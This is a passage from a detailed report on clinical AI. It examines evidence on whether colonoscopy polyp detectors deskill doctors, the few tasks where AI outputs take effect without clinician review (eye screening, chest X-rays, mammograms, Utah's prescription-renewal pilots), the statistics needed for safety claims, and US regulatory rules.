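| Lower vigilance | Results on tool-free days are low while the doctor uses the tool on other days, but recover soon after its removal and are normal in a formal test |
| Never-skilling | Trainees who learned with the tool do worse without it than trainees at the same stage who learned unaided |
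| Mis-skilling | Without the tool, the doctor still misses the kinds of growth that it misses, although her overall rate may not change |

In experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians came to believe that a drug worked better in patients whom an AI had wrongly labelled as sensitive to it, which resembles mis-skilling. A doctor's detection rate can also fall just because her later patients had fewer adenomas.

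### The fall in detection at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, analysed past colonoscopies from 8 September 2021 to 9 March 2022. The centres began using ENDO-AID, Olympus's polyp detector, in late November and December 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the equipment automatically turned the detector on or off according to the date. The team compared colonoscopies from about three months before the detector arrived with those done on days without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its arrival, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

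The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms and for differences between doctors, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

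Detection of the most worrying growths did not fall. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and six cancers before the tool arrived and eight afterwards. These numbers are too small to rule out a change, but they suggest that any extra misses were mostly of less dangerous adenomas.

Such a fall could raise patients' risk of bowel cancer. In a 2014 study by Corley and colleagues, each one-point rise in the detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of bowel cancer and a 5% lower risk of fatal bowel cancer, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening, Diagnosis and Treatment. A New Era*. If the relationship also holds in reverse, a six-point fall would raise the risk of bowel cancer by about 20% (1/0.97⁶ ≈ 1.20) and the risk of fatal bowel cancer by about 36% (1/0.95⁶ ≈ 1.36). Given the confidence interval for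 the fall, the increase in the risk of bowel cancer could be anywhere from 5% to 38%.

The absolute increase would be much smaller. *Interval Colorectal Cancers in a Fecal Immunochemical Test–Based Screening Program* followed 172,536 people who had a colonoscopy after a positive stool test. Between 2004 and 2018, as hospitals' detection rates rose, the rate of cancers that appeared after the colonoscopy fell from 3.46 to 1.04 per 1,000 people a year. At the lower rate, a 20% increase would mean about one extra cancer a year for every 5,000 people examined.

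Even that estimate may be too high for the Polish patients, because Corley and colleagues reported only an association. A doctor who starts to miss small adenomas but still finds the advanced ones may put her patients at less risk than the calculation implies.

### Was the tool to blame?

All four centres introduced the tool within the same three weeks, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the fall. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 before the tool was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done without it. The extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or busier doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent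 inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test the second explanation.

The four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 earlier examinations, which is surprisingly even for a study that set out to include every eligible one. Their counts of later examinations done without the tool range from 110 to 192. If each centre instead selected about 200 earlier examinations, the rise in volume could be partly an artefact, and how they selected them would matter.

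The later group had more men (45.4% against 38.0%), who tend to have more adenomas, but it was also slightly younger (median age 59 against 62), and younger patients tend to have fewer. The team adjusted for both, though it divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over. More than a third of patients had no recorded reason for the examination. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for American gastroenterologists, adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to examination without the tool.

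The size of the fall also varied greatly between centres. The table gives detection rates without the tool, calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Centre | Before the tool arrived | Afterwards, on tool-free days | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Without Centre 3, the overall fall would be 4.5 points, which chance could explain. The two centres with the highest starting rates fell the most, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean. A rate that is unusually high in one period, partly by luck, tends to be closer to average in the next. The same may apply to individual doctors. The five women's combined rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that chance could easily explain. It seems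 more likely that a few of the doctors had an exceptionally good autumn than that the tool affected women so much more than men.

The results with the tool switched on are even harder to explain by lost skill alone. In the later period, doctors using the detector found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%), also below their 28.4% before they had it. In a randomised trial that the team cites, this detector raised the rate by about a fifth, so one might have expected the Polish doctors to reach about 34%. Perhaps they had become so much less attentive that they fell short of their old rate even with help. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, which would lower the rates with and without the detector and leave the usual gap between them. The second explanation is simpler, but the data fit either.

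Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that trials of polyp detectors may exaggerate the tool's benefit. In many trials, the same doctors examine some patients with the tool and others without it, and using the tool may make them worse at the tool-free examinations. At the Polish centres, the tool appears to raise detection by 2.9 points compared with tool-free examinations in the same months, but to lower it by 3.1 points compared with the months before. Zhou replies that this conclusion is hard to support without checking each trial's design, including whether the doctors in the comparison group had ever used the tool. If the later Polish patients had fewer adenomas, the comparison with earlier months is the misleading one.

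Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*. In December 2025 the journal published three letters about the study. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and could not be definitive. They called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

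### Three years at a Japanese hospital

Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for much longer, from January 2021 to December 2023, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025). Their hospital installed a detector in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with the detector to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

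The team tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total that goes up when a doctor finds an adenoma in an examination and down when she doesn't. If the expected detection rate is 25%, for example, finding an adenoma adds 0.75 and finding none subtracts 0.25. The total stays roughly level for a doctor who performs as expected, rises for one who does better and falls for one who does worse.

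In examinations without the tool, doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before it was introduced had a steeper learning curve. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant change. Okumura and colleagues conclude that detection without the tool did not decline over the three years.

An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, goes further and interprets the results as the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors and may help the better ones learn. However, a climbing line is only weak evidence of learning, because it can also mean that a good doctor has stayed good. Doctors also improve with ordinary practice, and the study had no group that worked for three years and never used the detector. A larger gain from experience could therefore have hidden a small loss of skill.

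The editorial also contrasts these results with the Polish ones, saying that detection in Poland fell especially among less experienced doctors. The Polish study does not report this, and all its doctors were highly experienced. The editorial does point out that the Japanese team included developers of the detector, and that the doctors in the Japanese study all worked at one hospital and included no beginners.

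The Japanese team also replied to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter suggesting that the detector distracts doctors from dangerous growths. *Reply to Henry and East* reports that doctors found 72 severely abnormal adenomas with the tool and 79 without it, and 16 invasive cancers with it and 31 without it.

The difference in severely abnormal adenomas looks trivial in those counts but much larger in the percentages from the same reply (3.0% and 4.6%), which don't fit 2,356 patients in each group. The percentages may be shares of all the growths that doctors found, in which case the tool would lower them simply by adding many small adenomas to the total. The difference in cancers remains, and the team thinks the more likely cause is an unmeasured difference between the two groups of patients. That would also make the detection rates a less reliable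 measure of skill.

### What happened when Norwegian clinics removed the tool

The Polish and Japanese doctors kept using a detector for some patients, so neither study could separate the effects of lost skill from those of lower vigilance. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics work without a detector, then with GI Genius, then without it again, between November 2021 and June 2025. The target was at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

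The team counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, instead of measuring adenomas. The Norwegian quality registry uses this measure because it requires no laboratory result.

| Doctors | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the tool, with an odds ratio of 1.43 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84), but the experienced doctors did not. After the tool was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from its starting point, with odds ratios of 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) for the less experienced doctors and 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) for the experienced ones.

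The less experienced group's rise from 31.9% to 36.3% seems to reflect which doctors did the examinations rather than lasting learning. Three of the seven doctors did only 56 colonoscopies between them after the tool was removed, and all three had started with below-average rates, so the doctors with higher rates counted for more in the last phase. The rise almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for differences between doctors.

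Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish fall, if real, may disappear after doctors stop using the tool. That would mean doctors had become less vigilant rather than less skilled. Budzyń and colleagues cite small experiments that make this plausible. In one, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy video while a detector was on. In another, readers of mammograms found fewer abnormalities when they expected AI support.

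The Norwegian results can't prove this explanation, because the doctors showed no decline to recover from. The study could also have missed a modest loss. The team planned for at least 688 examinations per phase in each group to detect a change from 30% to 35%, but the usual formula gives about 1,370. The results also would not show a change in the detection of polyps smaller than 5 mm, and the unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland suggests that a loss might appear first in smaller growths.

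The last phase also took months, and by then the less experienced doctors had a year or more of additional practice, which could have offset some loss of skill. A plot of detection against the number of examinations since the tool's removal would help separate lost skill from lower vigilance, because lower vigilance should cause a dip that fades quickly.

Still, among experienced doctors, the interval of 0.76 to 1.12 excludes a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, at least for polyps of 5 mm or more. The Norwegian study is therefore moderate evidence against a large, permanent loss of skill.

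### Trainees who learn with the tool

Experienced doctors learned to find polyps before the tool existed, so studies of them can't show never-skilling. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each of six Polish doctors did without AI after training. Their training included at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. Three had trained with ENDO-AID, the detector used in Budzyń and colleagues' study, and three without it.

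The doctors who had trained with the tool found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%, the opposite of what never-skilling would produce. They also found more sessile lesions, flat growths that are easy to overlook (12.5% against 7.1%). They took longer to inspect the bowel (9 minutes against 8), although inspection times were missing for 38% of examinations. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that these doctors had learned from the tool's frequent alerts to look in more detail.

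The confidence interval for the difference in adenoma detection, 2.9 to 7.6 points, makes the result seem more certain than it is. The interval is based on the 6,000 patients, but only six doctors received the training. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. With so much variation, three doctors could easily have a detection rate five points higher than three others, whatever their training. The paper does not describe randomly assigning trainees to the tool, so the groups may also have differed from the start.

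The result for flat growths is also relevant to mis-skilling. In one of the three letters about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that trainees will learn to look for the tool's marks instead of for polyps. They are most concerned about growths that the tools rarely help doctors find, such as serrated lesions, which are often flat. If doctors had learned to overlook what the tool overlooks, they should miss more of these growths even when working without it. Orzeszko and colleagues found the opposite, while Budzyń and colleagues did not include most serrated lesions in their detection rate. Replying to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that a loss of skill could be greater for serrated lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort.

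These results may not carry over to trainees in other fields. Someone learning to spot polyps can closely inspect the area marked by each box on the screen and immediately see what she overlooked. A trainee who reads an LLM's diagnosis before forming her own may get much less practice at diagnostic reasoning. The experiments on automation bias showed that inexperienced radiologists follow wrong advice more often, but they didn't test how well those radiologists could later read images without the tool. In Nairobi, clinicians' visits began with fewer red alerts as the months passed. The clinicians may have been learning from their tool, or they may only have learned what to write to avoid the alerts.

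### Does a lost skill matter if the tool stays?

In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and give their attention to something else. A doctor who no longer has to watch every frame for polyps could spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or on deciding which growths matter. The researchers call this shift skill reallocation and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that people need when the tool is absent or wrong.

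An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre sums up the argument for not worrying about lost skill as "who cares if more cancer is identified", and replies that an unsupervised AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas slightly more often with the tool than without it in the same months, but that difference could be due to chance. They found adenomas less often with the tool than they had before it arrived. The study therefore doesn't show that more cancer was identified.

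Whether patients gain overall depends partly on how often the tool is available. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 28% of patients before she has a detector, and afterwards in 34% with it and 22% without it. If she uses it in a share q of examinations, her overall rate is 34q + 22(1 − q), which exceeds 28 only if q is more than a half. At the Polish centres, the rate with the tool was itself below the old rate, so no value of q would be enough. If the tool caused the whole change, the centres would have been better off without it, but it is far from certain that it did.

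Tools also fail to run more often than buyers might expect. The software used in Dublin to detect lung clots did not analyse about a fifth of eligible scans. A doctor who has come to depend on a detector may also move to a hospital that doesn't have one. Zhou's own hospital tried a detector for three months, found no improvement (adenomas were found in 40.1% of patients with the tool and 41.8% without it) and did not keep it.

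The comparison between clinical AI and a calculator fails mainly because a calculator is almost never wrong. A doctor using a polyp detector has to recognise false marks, notice missed polyps and steer the camera to areas that are out of view. Levartovsky and Kopylov note that current detectors don't warn a doctor who has exposed too little of the bowel or withdrawn the camera too fast. A doctor who can't find or recognise polyps without help has little basis for correcting the tool.

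Losing some skills matters less than losing others. A doctor who uses an AI scribe may become slower at typing notes without any harm to patients, but she still has to know what a good note contains, or she won't notice what the draft omits. A hospital can ask whether clinicians use the fading skill to check a tool's output. If they do, losing it makes the tool's mistakes more dangerous, even if the tool is always available.

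### Ways to preserve skill

Levartovsky and Kopylov want trainees to have regular sessions with the AI off, formal tests of competence, and lessons on the growths that AI tools handle badly. Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend practice without AI, either in routine work or in simulation. These are proposals, and neither letter reports a trial of whether they preserve skill.

The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that tool-free days are enough. In the later period, doctors did 47% of the examinations in the analysis without the detector, and detection fell in those examinations. If the tool caused the fall, regular work without the tool did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also worked both with and without a detector, but their detection did not fall. Testing this safeguard would require comparing doctors who had regular breaks from the tool with doctors who used it all the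 time, which neither study did. Deliberate practice, in which a teacher shows trainees what they missed, may also work better than turning off the software.

Pedersen and colleagues would give detectors first to trainees and doctors early in their careers, because only the less experienced doctors found more polyps with the tool. This partly conflicts with the advice to have trainees work without it. Always using the tool may help a trainee's current patients, but she may serve future patients better if she sometimes works without it. A training programme could reduce the conflict by having her practise unaided on recorded examinations, where missing a polyp would not harm a patient.

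Another safeguard is to have clinicians read the case before they see the AI's output, as radiologists did in the German breast screening programme. This way they practise the full task on every case. The German study measured cancer detection, not whether the radiologists kept their skill. Clinicians who know that an alert will follow may put less effort into the first reading. In a live colonoscopy, the doctor would have to inspect the bowel twice, so this safeguard suits recorded images and written cases better.

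Hospitals could also measure each clinician's results with and without AI separately, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one doctor's detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies done without AI before the tool's introduction and another 820 afterwards. The Polish doctors averaged 42 before and 34 after. A test using recorded cases with known answers would give a result much sooner, because the hospital could include polyps in half the clips. However, people concentrate when they know they are being tested, so a doctor who scores well might still search carelessly in routine work. Hospitals would need the test to detect lost skill and pooled results from routine work to detect lower vigilance.

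## What runs without a clinician checking each output, and what the rules require

If clinicians miss many of a tool's errors, their review adds less safety than it seems to. For a few tasks, developers and health authorities have let an output take effect before any clinician has checked the case. The tool's error rate and any later checks then matter much more.

### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, long before the patient notices it. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks for this damage in general practices without an eye specialist. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software reports either that the patient has more than mild damage and should see a specialist, or that the result is negative and the patient should come back in twelve months. If the photographs are too poor to grade, even after another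 attempt, the patient goes to a specialist.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the tool on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites in 2017. A specialist reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes to provide the correct diagnoses. The tool had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and gave a result for 96.1% of patients.

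About a quarter of the people in the main analysis had the disease, so about 4% of those with a negative result had it too. That is a lot for a tool whose results nobody checks. It is tolerable because the damage usually progresses slowly and next year's photographs offer another chance to find it, although whatever caused a miss this year may cause another next year. Many of these patients would otherwise have had no eye examination, so finding seven cases in eight is a large gain. The trial measured the quality of the tool's output but did not follow patients to see whether fewer of them lost their sight.

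### Chest X-rays with nothing to report

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has been certified in Europe since 2022 to report chest X-rays by itself when it finds nothing abnormal. It leaves every other X-ray to a radiologist. Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, ran it on past X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals, with specialist radiologists deciding which were abnormal.

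| | Abnormal | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool would report as normal | 10 | 120 | 130 |
| Tool leaves to a radiologist | 1,090 | 309 | 1,399 |
| Total | 1,100 | 429 | 1,529 |

The tool's sensitivity was 99.1%, and it missed only one of 617 X-rays with a critical finding. Yet 10 of the 130 X-rays (about 8%) that it would have reported as normal were abnormal. This share is again due to high prevalence, as nearly three-quarters of these hospital patients had an abnormal X-ray. If only one in ten did, about 0.4% of the X-rays reported as normal would be abnormal.

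Because of this caution, radiologists would still have had to report more than nine X-rays in ten. If the tool gets a report wrong, the main safeguard is the doctor who ordered the X-ray, who can look at the image and may see the patient again if the symptoms persist. Oxipit also recommends that hospitals start with an audit of old X-rays and a period of supervised use. The Danish study ran the tool on old X-rays, and no patient went home with a wrong report from it, so the study can't show how often a second doctor would have noticed one.

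### Mammograms that only software reads

In the MASAI trial and the German screening programme, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The German figures give some idea of what would happen if nobody read the ones the software tagged as normal. The group screened with AI had about 260,000 women and about 1,670 detected cancers, 20 of them on mammograms tagged as normal. If nobody had read those mammograms, screening would have missed about 1.2% of the detected cancers and avoided 1,905 recalls and more than half of the reading.

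The 20 cancers are probably a minimum. The radiologists could see the tag and spent much less time on these mammograms, so they may have overlooked others. A better count would include cancers that appeared in the following two years among women whose mammograms the software had tagged as normal.

*An Artificial Intelligence–based Mammography Screening Protocol for Breast Cancer* (Lauritzen et al., 2022) included such later cancers in a simulation using 114,421 Danish screening examinations. Software alone cleared the mammograms with the lowest scores and recalled the women with the highest, and radiologists' readings decided the rest. This arrangement found 779 of 1,118 cancers, compared with 791 for the radiologists' original double reading, and reduced the number of mammograms radiologists had to read by 62.6%. But the simulation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms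 as they did before. They would see a higher share of cancers and no easy cases, which could make them more alert or more tired.

Missed diagnoses are easier to find later in breast screening than in most of medicine. Women return after about two years, and programmes can use cancer registries to find cancers that appeared in between. A programme that let software clear mammograms could therefore measure the software's miss rate, but only after about two years. By then, a faulty version could have cleared hundreds of thousands of examinations.

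### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah allowed the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions with AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the service covers 190 common drugs and charges $4 per renewal. The company describes each step in Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent dose. Patients then answer questions about whether the drug works, their other medications, side effects, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

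The system sends a request to a physician if the database shows a different dose, the information conflicts, or the answers suggest a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. If the system can't read the label or match the name on it, it turns the patient away.

Review shrinks in three phases. Physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it goes. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. However, Becker's Hospital Review and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) both describe the first threshold as 250 in each class of medicine. The draft's drug list has at least nine classes, so a per-class threshold would require about nine times as many advance checks. It is also more sensible, since a good record with antihistamines gives little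 reason to trust the system with blood thinners.

The pilot began with a doctor approving every renewal, although many reports described it as AI renewing prescriptions without a doctor. After about three months, the state's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* still listed the pilot in its first phase. Nonalgorithmic, citing an investigation published by the Utah radio station KUER, reports 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. If only completed renewals count towards the thresholds, that is too few to reach the last phase under either version of the rule. Utah has therefore produced useful evidence about the quality of the AI's recommendations, but almost none about what happens when nobody checks them.

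### What the agreement rates mean

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the state's results for the first five months.

| What the AI did | Share of cases | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 72% | 91% | 9%, wanted more information |
| Passed the case to a physician | 28% | 69% | 31%, thought this overcautious |

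The 9% is more worrying because those renewals, about 6.5% of all cases, would have gone to the pharmacy without review. Most may have been harmless, since when a physician wants a recent blood test, the result is often normal. The state reported that Doctronic's analyses rated the risk in disagreements as minor to moderate at most. Nonalgorithmic reports that two reviewing physicians both disagreed with the AI over safety in 13 renewals, but it doesn't say how many renewals were reviewed, so the rate is unknown.

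Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Before the launch, it told regulators that its system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases, but Becker's Hospital Review notes that these were urgent care cases, which is a different task. Agreement is also a weak measure when one answer is right most of the time. If doctors would renew 95% of a set of requests, a program that approved everything would agree with them 95% of the time and catch none of the dangerous requests. The state's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but the reviewers and the AI could all have been missing the same blood test result.

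This is the main objection of the pilot's critics. Nonalgorithmic quotes a commentary in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues, who found no public evidence that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes and wrote that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The drug list includes flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat but can be dangerous after a heart attack. The system asks about new illnesses, so it should catch a patient who mentions having a heart attack last month, but it may not catch one who was told about "some strain on the heart" and didn't think it worth mentioning.

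The American College of Physicians likewise told the medical board that a refill request can be an opportunity to notice a worsening condition. The state's reply, that doctors also renew prescriptions with little information, is reasonable. In May 2026, the AI office weighed both points in a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) on whether the pilot should require access to the patient's record. The state's slides later listed better record access among the pilot's improvements. A fair evaluation would compare the pilot with how doctors actually handle renewals, many of which they approve between appointments without speaking to the patient. No published results from the pilot include that comparison.

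In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter of protest, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They wanted the state to suspend the pilot, which nobody had consulted them about. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the state refused because physicians were still reviewing every decision. That reason applies only to the pilot's first phase.

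Utah has since approved more pilots, with some changes. Nolla Health's AI has been writing first prescriptions for acne since 5 October, choosing among eight creams and gels (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*, 2026). Physicians check prescriptions for the first 100 patients beforehand, those for the next 400 weekly, and then at least 10% each month. The board chose the physician who oversees this. Deciding on a first prescription is harder than deciding on a renewal, but the wrong acne cream will usually do no more than irritate the skin.

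August AI will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the company will start with lower-risk drugs, have better access to records and undergo outside evaluation. HealthDay adds that it needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight. This is better than reducing oversight after a fixed number of patients, because the state can look at the results first.

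### A physician who approves the plan afterwards

A middle course is for AI to do most of the consultation and a physician to make the decision later. Vedadi and colleagues at Google (2025) tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. Their system, g-AMIE, interviewed patients by text but was not allowed to give them individual medical advice. It then wrote a summary, a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician edited these and decided whether the message could go out.

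The team compared it with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians working under the same restrictions, who also passed their plans to a supervising physician. Across 60 scenarios with actors playing patients, raters preferred the AI's interviews and plans, and the final decisions were better. Supervision took less time than a full consultation had in the team's earlier work.

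The team acknowledges that the comparison probably underestimates the clinicians, who do not normally interview patients without being allowed to advise them. The trial measured the quality of decisions in cases played by actors and did not measure effects on health. This arrangement also keeps case-by-case review, along with its weaknesses. The supervising physician reads a fluent account of a conversation she did not have, and a symptom the AI never asked about won't be in it.

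### What makes a task suitable

Eye screening, normal chest X-rays and mammograms each involve a narrow question with two or three possible answers, so researchers can define an error and count it. Each has a reference standard, a trusted way to find the right answer, such as expert grading or a biopsy. The software can abstain and pass the case to a clinician, which takes time but adds no risk for the patient. If the software does make a mistake, someone may still discover it before it does serious harm.

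These features depend on each other. A tool can safely abstain on a case only if a clinician has time to review it, and a second chance to find a disease helps only if the disease progresses slowly enough. The table applies the same conditions to other tasks.

| Task | Narrow question | Reference standard | Safe way to abstain | Route for correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | Yes | Expert grading of better images | Referral to a specialist | Repeat after a year |
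| Normal chest X-rays | Yes | Panel of radiologists | Normal reporting | Doctor who ordered the X-ray |
| Mammograms | Yes | Biopsies and cancer registries | Normal reading | Next screening, audits |
| Prescription renewals | Partly | Other physicians' opinions | Physician, if the system has the relevant facts | Pharmacist, patient, spot checks |
| Visit notes | No | Recording, but reviewers disagree | None for omissions | A patient or later clinician who happens to notice |
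| General diagnostic advice | No | Often only the later course of the illness | Referral, if the tool recognises the need | Patient who gets worse and returns |

Prescription renewals are a middle case because only a few answers are permitted, but the right one can depend on any part of the patient's life. A pharmacist may notice a drug interaction, but nobody at the pharmacy will see that a thyroid dose has been slightly too high for a year.

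Note drafting does poorly on all of these criteria. A note contains dozens of statements that could each be wrong, and it could omit any number of things. A recording could serve as the reference standard, but the measured error rate would still depend heavily on how strict the reviewers were, as it did in Fox and colleagues' audit. A scribe could leave a gap where the sound was unclear, but it can't flag a fact that it has wrongly left out as unimportant. An error in the record may also spread before anyone corrects it.

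Some small parts of a note might not need a clinician to check them. For example, software could check every time that the dose in the note matches the dose on the prescription, because that is a narrow question with a definite answer. This would make the clinician's review easier but would not replace it.

Unlike a tool that drafts notes, a tool that gives general diagnostic advice can always abstain by telling the patient to see a doctor. But it has to identify when to do so, and the dangerous cases are those in which a serious illness resembles a trivial one. Advice limited to one question, such as whether a sore throat needs a test for bacteria, would be much easier to evaluate than advice on any problem a patient might raise.

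### How many cases a safety claim needs

Suppose a tool misses a share m of diseased cases. The chance that it misses none in a test with n such cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. Statisticians take as the 95% upper bound the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 diseased cases without a miss, the true miss rate could still be 1 in 100. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, a developer needs 3,000 diseased cases without a miss, or more cases if there are any misses. If 1% of people have the disease, finding 3,000 cases means testing about 300,000 people.

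| Misses in the test | 95% upper bound | Diseased cases needed to claim 1 in 1,000 | People to test if 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 | 470,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7,800 | 780,000 |

By this standard, ChestLink's one miss in 617 critical X-rays is compatible with a miss rate as high as about 1 in 130. In Utah, no adverse events in 600 renewals would be compatible with harm in as many as 1 in 200, even if the company had heard about every case. If physicians found no serious errors among the 1,250 patients covered by the first two phases of review, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 400.

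Spot checks add little protection against rare errors. Suppose the system renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and ten are seriously wrong. Physicians who review a random 5% will miss all ten about 60% of the time, and even a 10% sample will miss them all about 35% of the time. Physicians would do better to concentrate on the drugs and patients for which an error would be most dangerous, and to use random checks mainly to estimate the overall error rate.

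Developers can avoid testing 300,000 people by collecting old cases in which the patient is known to have had the disease. This works well for images, but the collection has to include subtle cases that doctors initially missed, or the tool will look better than it is. In a test in ordinary practice, someone has to find out whether the disease was present in the people the tool cleared as well as in those it flagged. The London study of lung clots did this for only a small fraction of the cleared scans, so it could not support a claim of this kind. Updating the model also weakens the evidence, because the old results are for software no longer in use.

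A bound of 1 in 1,000 is not always the right target. IDx-DR misses about one case in eight, and radiologists in MASAI's standard group missed about a quarter of the cancers that appeared by the end of follow-up. A tool that replaces a reader has to do at least as well as that reader, and showing that it does requires a direct comparison. A much stricter bound makes sense where a miss can kill within hours, or where the error rate is already very low.

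### United States

Under US law, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, so its maker does not need FDA authorisation. The FDA explains the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that it revised in January 2026. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must use ordinary medical information to support a health professional's decision, and the professional must be able to review the basis of its recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

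Software that detects polyps or reads mammograms fails this test because it analyses images. A tool like AI Consult, which reads a typed record and gives reasons for its warnings, could pass. The revised guidance is also more lenient than the previous version towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

The test depends on whether the software makes review possible, and doesn't require the clinician to review anything. The experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that she will, or that reading an explanation would help her spot an error. An LLM can also write a plausible justification for advice it produced in some other way, so the justification may not reveal the real basis.

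Under other federal rules, clinicians can use "model cards" to look up how an AI tool in their record system was trained and tested. HealthDay reports that the health department's IT office has proposed removing the cards, arguing that few people used them. The American Hospital Association and the American College of Physicians object that clinicians need this information to trust a tool.

The proposal would also end a requirement that developers of record systems test their designs on real users. Leigh Burchell, an executive at one developer, instead thinks companies would still have to run the tests but would no longer have to report the results. Public comment closed in February 2026, and the proposal was still not final in May. If it takes effect, the FDA will exempt software on the grounds that clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations, while another office removes one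 of the ways they can do so.

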